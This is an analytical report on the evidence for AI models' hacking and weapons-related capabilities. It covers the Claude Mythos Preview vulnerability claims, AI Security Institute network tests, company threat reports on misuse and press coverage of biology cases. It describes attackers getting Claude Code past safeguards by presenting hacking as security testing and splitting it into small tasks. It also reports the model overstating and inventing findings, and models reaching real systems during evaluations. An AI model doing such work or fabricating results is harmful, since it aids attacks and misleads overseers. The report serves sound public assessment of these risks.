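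Simulated networks are a harder test because an early mistake can block every later step. AISI's first widely cited one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

A model that searches real software for unknown flaws can't have memorised them, so each confirmed discovery is genuine. But many flaws are minor, and some are almost impossible to exploit.

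### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. It said many were critical and that the flaws affected every major operating system and web browser.

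Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. One example was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, which is still cheap for a serious flaw and several dozen lesser findings.

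The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had checked 198 reports by hand, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports were equally reliable, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But the company sends the most serious-looking reports for human review, so the 198 may not have been typical. Developers had also fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret for good reason, so outsiders could not yet check most of the total. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let it prove later that it had them in April.

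Anthropic's other main claim was about writing exploits. Its previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, or in about 72% of its attempts. However, the test imitated Firefox without some of its normal defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell to 4.4%. The 72% figure is therefore not the chance of breaking into an up-to-date browser, but the comparison is still evidence of a jump in ability, because Opus 4.6 faced the same test.

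In another test, Anthropic ran its models from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program. Mythos Preview did so ten times, which is a new ability with a success rate of about one in 700.

### The charge that it was marketing

The best-known criticism came from Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he calls the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Anthropic's programme had offered him access to the model, but he never received it. Instead, someone who already had access used the model to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report on 6 May.

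The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that the model found flaws better than earlier tools.

That is strong evidence about one scan of one program, but curl was an unusually hard case. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. The scan also didn't find everything that was left. By late May the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, a record for the project, and only one is known to have come from Mythos Preview, though the team may have fixed some of the others before the scan. Stenberg acknowledges that the model might do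 much better on other software. He also writes that AI tools find security flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser.

Mozilla had a very different experience. Work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one version of Firefox, and work with an early Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in a later one, according to Mozilla figures quoted by the security specialist Bruce Schneier in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*.

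The software's own developers accepted and repaired these flaws, which makes them much better evidence than a company's count of its unverified findings. But they don't show that Mythos Preview was twelve times as good as Opus 4.6. Mozilla had built software that let the models run code to check suspected flaws, which filtered out many false alarms, and the two searches may have differed in effort and cost. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the advance was in finding so many so quickly.

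Developers at both projects say that AI-generated flaw reports improved abruptly. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the Firefox developers write that a few months earlier such reports had mostly been "unwanted slop", easy to generate and slow to check. Stenberg dates the change at curl to around March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so other models must have been responsible for at least the start of the improvement.

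### Smaller models, and the difference between finding and exploiting

AISLE, a start-up whose AI tools had already found flaws in curl, tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's showcase results with small models that anyone can download. It reported that some of these models could recognise several of the same vulnerabilities. But AISLE gave them the relevant pieces of code, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs, which is harder. A convincing reproduction would also include plenty of sound code, to show how often the small models raise false alarms.

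AISLE's result undermines the idea that only a giant, secret model can understand such flaws. A defender could divide a program into small pieces and have a cheap model check each one. But the result doesn't show that the small models could have done what Mythos Preview did. AISLE also had its own commercial interest in the answer, since it sells a competing approach.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, two abilities that much of the dispute had conflated. The curl scan and AISLE's experiment are almost entirely about finding flaws.

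For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was three months ahead (1 to 5). Even a three-month lead over the trend would be a clear advance for Mythos Preview, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the central estimates suggest because the two intervals overlap.

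It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The new model may explain the rise, but Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using it, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget and tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's real advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Both help developers a lot when they have to check every report by hand.

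Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploit-writing was therefore accurate, and its claim of a leap in finding flaws was plausible but less well supported. Stenberg was right that the model had added little to curl's security, but "primarily marketing" is an overstatement if applied to the model's abilities as a whole.

Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model are harder to establish. The announcement brought the company enormous publicity, but withholding a product also costs money. Evidence about the motive would not settle how dangerous the model was, because a claim that is good marketing can also be true.

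### What the AI Security Institute found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system.

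The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anyone who cited the result as proof that AI could break into any company ignored that uncertainty.

GPT-5.5 soon gave sceptics another argument. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert puzzles, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in the same comparison. It also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Some people asked why Anthropic had raised such alarm about Mythos Preview if OpenAI could launch an equally capable model without a catastrophe.

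Part of the answer is that AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version Anthropic's partners used. The later version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would show a gap of six to three by luck almost one time in five. But the Cooling Tower result and the newer exploit benchmarks also suggest that the later version was stronger. The sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version fairly, but their conclusion didn't apply to the later one.

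A few quiet weeks after one launch were not strong evidence of safety either. Carlini and colleagues had predicted that attackers might gain the advantage in the short term and defenders in the long term. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. As late as 3 November, experts had seen no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, British officials described a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, all of which exploited familiar kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

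Withholding a model delays public access to similar abilities for only a limited time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on its hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A lag of that length would put downloadable models level with April's Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because the comparison didn't show whether downloadable models would repeat that spring's unusually large jump. The downloadable models AISI tested also put up little resistance to hacking tasks, and when one refused, asking again was usually enough to make it comply.

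### The models of late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built a benchmark of complete attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. This was a modest gain over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release two months earlier.

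The next large jump in performance came from an OpenAI model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests, run with OpenAI on real systems, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, solved 34. The newer model still failed more than 60% of the challenges.

AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a tougher network called Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, and the designers followed many standard defensive practices. They had deliberately left a route for the model to find in earlier networks, but not in this one. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

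Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, at a median cost of about $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested their own theories about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in these exercises.

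The result addresses one of the main objections to the April tests, that the models had only followed a route someone had laid out for them. Other objections still apply. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could break in from outside.

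AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so members of the public would not get the same help from the released model unless they got round them. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its Preparedness Framework, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists. AISI's findings support that rating. The rating rests on a direct demonstration, whereas companies made their biology decisions in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger.

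No human team attempted Zero Energy, so the test doesn't show whether the model is faster than human hackers. Some coverage implied that it was by comparing the model's five-hour solution with the five months spent building the test, which is a different task. AISI has not yet published results for Anthropic's models on the same network, so the test also doesn't show which company is ahead.

Security evaluations have not reliably kept models away from real systems. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means.

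### How much AI helps people who attack systems

None of these results comes from a controlled comparison of people with and without AI. Few such studies of hacking have been published, and there is no well-known equivalent of the 153-person laboratory trial in biology, let alone one that separates beginners from professionals. Uplift has therefore been measured less well in hacking than in biology, even though there is better evidence of what AI can do in hacking.

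The closest evidence on non-specialists in the Mythos Preview material is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious type of flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This shows that a non-specialist can get such a result, but not how often the engineers failed. The engineers also weren't typical beginners, since they worked at an AI company.

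Still, a capability test reveals more about uplift in hacking than in biology, because a beginner who starts an agent doesn't need to carry out the attack. If the agent can finish The Last Ones alone, almost anyone who can launch it should be able to finish too. Few beginners could do so without it, so their uplift on that task must be large. Professionals could finish anyway, but the agent would save them time and money and let them attack more targets at once.

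Nobody has measured how much of this advantage would remain outside the test. A criminal has to get a capable model without effective safeguards, choose a target, avoid detection and turn access into money. Existing hacking tools are also free and often good, which raises the baseline an AI agent should be compared with. A useful trial would randomly assign beginners, trained security staff and experienced attackers to work with or without an agent, on a network with live defenders. It would need to record both how often they got in and how often they were caught.

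### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI held back a language model before Anthropic did. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs, but at first it released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right, but many headlines simply described the model as "too dangerous to release".

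In August 2019, two computer science graduates released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The expected flood of machine-written deception did not follow, so the months of delay can't explain its absence. The fear was premature for GPT-2, though much better models later made synthetic text cheap and common.

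The April 2026 announcement resembled the one about GPT-2. An AI company had again declared its own product too risky for the public, and had again received worldwide attention. The GPT-2 case was a good reason to ask for evidence before believing the new claim, and to doubt that one company's restraint would keep an ability scarce for long. The second doubt proved justified within weeks, when GPT-5.5 showed a similar ability.

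The GPT-2 precedent was a poor guide to whether the danger from Mythos Preview was real. In 2019 OpenAI was predicting how people would behave, and the harm depended on propagandists finding GPT-2's unreliable prose more useful than cheap human writing. In 2026 Anthropic was describing flaws in particular programs, which Mozilla could check, and Mozilla fixed 271 of them within weeks of the announcement. Stenberg didn't base his criticism on the precedent, because he had a scan of his own code to judge by. But anyone who dismissed Mythos Preview only because GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless was misled, since GPT-2's record didn't show what the new model could do.

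## What AI companies report about misuse of their models

Much of the public evidence about what criminals and governments do with AI comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish threat reports. These reports describe actual use, whereas hacking tests show only what a model can do when a tester gives it a target.

### How a company makes a threat report

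AI companies base their threat reports on their own records. A company's automated filters flag suspicious accounts, its investigators examine the conversations and look for linked accounts, and the company bans the users. It then publishes a few of these cases. For its September 2026 report, Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" activity it had found.

An AI company's records have a great advantage over other evidence because they include both the user's request and the model's answer. A police investigator who recovers malicious software may be unable to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

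However, a company sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. In one of the September cases, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Claude wrote the messages for about 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Another developer's model suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to appear in the apps, and an image model made the profile pictures.

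Outsiders can rarely check a threat report, because the conversations are private and the company usually withholds the victims' names. The main part they can check is any list of "indicators of compromise", the technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers. Other defenders can search their own systems for these traces.

A count of banned accounts doesn't measure how common misuse is. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a chatbot in each of two years. If the company bans 200 of them in the first year and better filters help it ban 400 in the second, bans double while misuse stays the same. A fall in bans would be just as hard to interpret, since the criminals might have moved to a competitor's model.

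### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. The company noticed the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

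The hackers had written software that split each attack into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. They presented the work as legitimate security testing. Claude searched for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data, but a person had to approve each move to a more serious stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work.

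That percentage excludes the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software, and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. This roughly fits the percentage, since someone who does only 10 to 20% of the work can in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But Klein made his estimate without a comparison, and the arithmetic ignores the time people spent building the software and checking Claude's output.

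Claude's output needed a lot of checking because the model "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some early descriptions of the campaign were also wrong. Anthropic's web summary at first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a rate perhaps a thousand times lower. CyberScoop's article had a careful headline but opened by saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, although 30 was the approximate number of targets.

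### What security researchers objected to

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He also said the attackers had used ordinary tools, which defenders could already detect. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with partners. Sharing them privately may have protected the partners, but it didn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account.

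Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she objected that people outside the company couldn't tell from its report which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools.

Others doubted the account as a whole. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt". In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get refusals. Tentler seems to have misread Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%, which is the share of the work that AI did. The company didn't publish how often Claude refused.

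Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted publicity, but offered no direct evidence.

David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro argued in Tech Monitor that people have to supervise Claude because it makes things up, and that an attack that depends on a commercial model fails when the provider closes the account. He expected AI to help criminals in polishing code, studying targets and writing convincing messages, "not in building complete attack chains from scratch".

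These were good reasons to distrust the word "autonomous", but they weren't evidence that the campaign hadn't happened. Anthropic's claim that its model had been used in the campaign was credible in November 2025, though only the company's own account supported it. Its broader conclusion that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially" was a claim about uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what attackers can already do. A single campaign, with no comparison to what the attackers could have done without AI, was weak evidence for that.

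### What later reports added

Earlier threat reports described more modest uses. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, which had mostly used AI for research, translation and simple coding. In October 2025, OpenAI still reported that attackers were using its models to speed up familiar methods rather than to gain new abilities.

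*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. The espionage campaign had the highest possible risk score and was unlike most of the misuse in the sample. Sancho's description of how criminals use AI fitted most of the accounts.

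The study also reports that the share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

The selection of accounts makes the trend harder to interpret. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) states that the 832 accounts are only a subset of those the company banned. The researchers needed enough detail to classify an account, and a user who runs a whole attack probably leaves more detail than one who asks for a single program. The risk score adds up points for the type of attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the 56% figure doesn't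 show that most AI-assisted attacks are dangerous. The number of attackers using AI may well be growing, as the study states, but percentages within a selected sample can't establish that.

The September 2026 report contains several cases that resemble the 2025 campaign. In one, hackers whom Anthropic links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised one of their tools, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer recognised it. In another, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took about 34 hours to collect login data for more than 40 companies, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

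These cases make it much less likely that Anthropic invented or badly misread the 2025 campaign. They also weaken Tentler's objection, because several apparently unrelated groups got Claude to do this kind of work. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for some of these cases, as Beaumont had wanted. The Russian group had broken into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but not necessarily its account of what the AI did.

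Easterly's question about the baseline is still open. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that this sort of crime existed before AI. The victims suffered real harm, but the report can't show how much less they would have suffered if the thieves hadn't used Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* put the hacking cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which is a fair summary. Anthropic's own heading, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", is a general claim about uplift, which a selection of striking cases supports only weakly.

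Google can also see attacks from the victim's side, because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's work with information from Google's Gemini model, and describes a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop.

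SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called this the first "confirmed" case, which is stronger than Google's "believe". The criminals planned a mass attack, but their mistakes probably interfered with it, and Google said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The case is good evidence that criminals tried to use AI in this way, but not that the exploit harmed anyone.

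### The biology cases of September 2026

The most widely reported part of Anthropic's September report describes five cases of biological research.

| Research topic | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Nothing on the original grant application, but later edited research documents | Blocked the application |
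| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Confined the work to older, weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a program for designing new ones | Hardly interfered |
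| Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with the design work and progress reports | Hardly interfered |

Anthropic banned accounts involved in the research, but the people behind the platform used for the chikungunya work returned within days. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, explaining that they were working scientists and that it did "not assert that they intended harm." It concluded that the cases were evidence of significant dual-use research by people linked to "state actors of concern" who routinely got round its access controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

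Anthropic's main claim is therefore that scientists, some with state support, used Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons. It says much less about uplift. It judged that Claude's help with the bird flu project was "primarily clerical". Claude may have saved someone days of writing on the orthopoxvirus grant application, but writing an application is far from making a virus. The company did not compare these scientists with similar ones who had no access to Claude, and it did not claim that any of the research had hurt anyone.

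Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many of the rest had potential military uses, so even this review doesn't give a rate of misuse.

Many headlines said that Anthropic had "blocked" the research, which is misleading for most of the five cases. The safeguards stopped the chikungunya application, but Claude did much of what the other scientists asked, and the company closed accounts afterwards. Anthropic said it designed its filter mainly to keep beginners from making known weapons, not to stop trained scientists from studying toxins. Readers who took "blocked" to mean that Claude had refused would have overestimated the safeguards.

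### How the press described the biology cases

Anthropic's wording partly caused the confusion. It opened its 154-page report by describing "threat actors" who had tried to use Claude for "malicious activity", a description that covered spies, fraudsters and biologists alike. It said only much later in the report that it was not accusing the biologists of intending harm.

Accounts of the biology cases ranged from careful to plainly wrong. Fox Business published *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and the New York Times published a story by Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. WDBO, a Florida radio station, ran the Associated Press story on its site as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* was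 stronger, as was Elgan's newsletter headline about rogue actors "already creating" bioweapons.

| Account | Wording | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business | "biological research that could potentially aid the development of biological weapons" | Use, with a possible consequence | Accurate |
| New York Times (Volz) | "several potential plots this year by scientists" | Use, with a suggestion of intent | Slightly overstated |
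| Associated Press (WDBO) | "bad actors" and "research that could have led to biological weapons" | Use, with an assertion of intent | Accurate about the research, unsupported about the people |
| Washington Examiner | "used the company’s artificial intelligence models to develop biological weapons" | Use, with an assertion of purpose | Overstated |
| Elgan | "Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI" | Use, with an assertion that production has begun | Overstated |

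None of these sentences is an uplift claim or a harm claim. But someone who reads that scientists used Claude "to develop biological weapons" will probably assume that Claude helped and that the weapons will soon exist.

Anthropic said that it was not alleging any intent to cause harm, and denied that the cases showed an imminent threat. Much of the difference in coverage comes from how reports treated these two disclaimers. Fox Business included the statement about intent. Volz reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, and quoted Klein as saying that the company didn't know whether it "was meant to be weaponised". The Associated Press explained that such research can lead to vaccines, but left out the statement about intent. The Washington Examiner's opening sentence stated the purpose of the research as fact, although Anthropic had said it couldn't determine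 it. Fox Business, the New York Times and the Associated Press omitted the denial of an imminent threat.

Smaller changes also mattered. Volz wrote that the scientists had used Anthropic's "leading" models, but the bird flu researcher had only older, weaker ones. A subheading in the Associated Press story was "Anthropic says it can't claim its models do no harm". Anthropic had written that it could no longer be sure its newest models were too weak to help a skilled person with dangerous research. The subheading replaced this uncertainty about whether its models could help with a statement about harm.

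Headlines tended to make stronger claims than the text beneath them. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, asserted what the scientists were trying to do, while the article's summary referred only to "potentially dangerous biological research". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* avoided this problem by including the word "possible". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* gave the clearest warning, telling readers that the company didn't know whether anyone was trying to make a deadly pathogen.

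Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, also used the report, saying that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams. That overstated what Anthropic had blocked, which was a grant application. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, expressed the same worry more accurately, noting that no US policy required companies to test their models for such dangers.

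### Whether the scientists were working on weapons

On the day Anthropic released its report, Gounder (2026) asked several specialists what the cases meant (*Anthropic report*). Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know what else the scientists had published, who paid them, what their institutions did and whether the country had an active programme. Anthropic had withheld the details an outsider would need to answer those questions.

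Koblentz pointed out that the pathogens in the report occur naturally and threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. His point applies better to chikungunya and bird flu than to the toxin projects. He added that a military institute may have defensive reasons for this work, since the US military also studies diseases that could affect its troops.

The scientists' efforts to hide who or where they were could indicate secrecy about a weapons programme, but Koblentz thought they might have wanted the best tools for their careers. Another specialist, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, also thought the cases could involve legitimate scientists getting around a regional block to get the help their American and European colleagues already had.

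Gounder's summary made the orthopoxvirus research sound more alarming than Anthropic's account did. She wrote that the application was for altering the viruses to better evade immune defences. According to Anthropic, the scientists wanted to identify a gene that helps the virus evade immunity and confirm that deleting it weakens the virus. The knowledge could be misused, but the proposed experiment had the opposite aim from the one she described.

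Two specialists who had read the report before publication were much more worried. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defense, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence in the report that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

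Weber wants to deny researchers in Russia, China and North Korea access to the best models because, he says, those countries continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Anthropic also cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist's innocent intentions therefore don't prove that the work is harmless.

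But Biopreparat also shows why these cases are hard to use as evidence. If weapons research looks like ordinary research, an investigator learns very little from finding that a project looks ordinary. Concealment is also weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 similar projects serves a weapons programme, and that scientists on those projects are three times as likely as other scientists to hide their identity. About one in 17 scientists who hide their identity would then be working on weapons, which is a reason for more suspicion, though an innocent explanation would still be far more likely.

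Concealing one's location may be weaker evidence than that, because anyone in a blocked country has to do it to use Claude. The request to keep the identities of toxins vague in progress reports is more suspicious because a regional block doesn't explain it, although ordinary confidentiality might.

Weber's description of the scientists as weapons developers goes beyond the published evidence, but his policy proposal doesn't depend on it. A company can reasonably restrict a powerful tool without knowing that a particular user is dangerous, if one mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic gave that reason for closing the accounts.

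In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who works on biological policy, argued that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them. He wrote that there was now "clear evidence" that some people will try to misuse AI. The hacking and fraud cases readily support that statement. In biology, there is clear evidence that scientists broke Anthropic's rules, but not that anyone tried to make a weapon.

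### Missiles and drones

A chapter of the same report that received less attention contains much stronger evidence of intent to build weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code "in place of human software engineers" to write guidance software for a rocket. It was also working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group test-fired the guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed.

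A team of freelancers in Russia worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They trained the recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded some of their code onto real circuit boards. A Chinese researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

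These projects were about weapons, whatever the researchers' motives. So the claim that people are using chatbots to develop weapons is accurate for missiles and drones, as far as Anthropic's account can be trusted. Much of what could be read of Elgan's newsletter covered these cases, so its subtitle about "advanced weapons" was closer to the evidence than its headline about bioweapons.

Elgan still overstated the number of weapons projects. He described all six cases in the chapter as serious attempts by "rogue actors" to develop weapons. In two of them, people used Claude to buy goods or to collect public information about a foreign weapon. In a third, Anthropic linked a proposal for an anti-torpedo system to an established Chinese defence manufacturer.

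The evidence that Claude made users more capable is weaker than the evidence of their intent. In the four cases of weapons development, the users already had expertise and access to hardware, and Claude mainly saved them programming work. The Yemeni group managed several copies of Claude as if they were a small engineering team, which suggests that Claude did save the group labour, but Anthropic didn't measure how long the same people would have taken without it. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and by the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had built simulation software that it could run without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the group has put a working weapon into service.

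## Statistics on AI-enabled crime and abuse

A threat report can show that a criminal used AI, but not how often criminals do. To measure what share of a crime is "AI-enabled", a researcher has to define the term, identify the cases that fit it, and know the total number of cases. The definition matters because a fraudster who corrects his spelling with a chatbot and one who clones the voice of a victim's relative have both used AI. Identifying cases is usually hardest, because a stolen password or a fluent email looks much the same whether or not the criminal used AI. Without a known total, a rise in AI cases may only mean that more people are looking for them.

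### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

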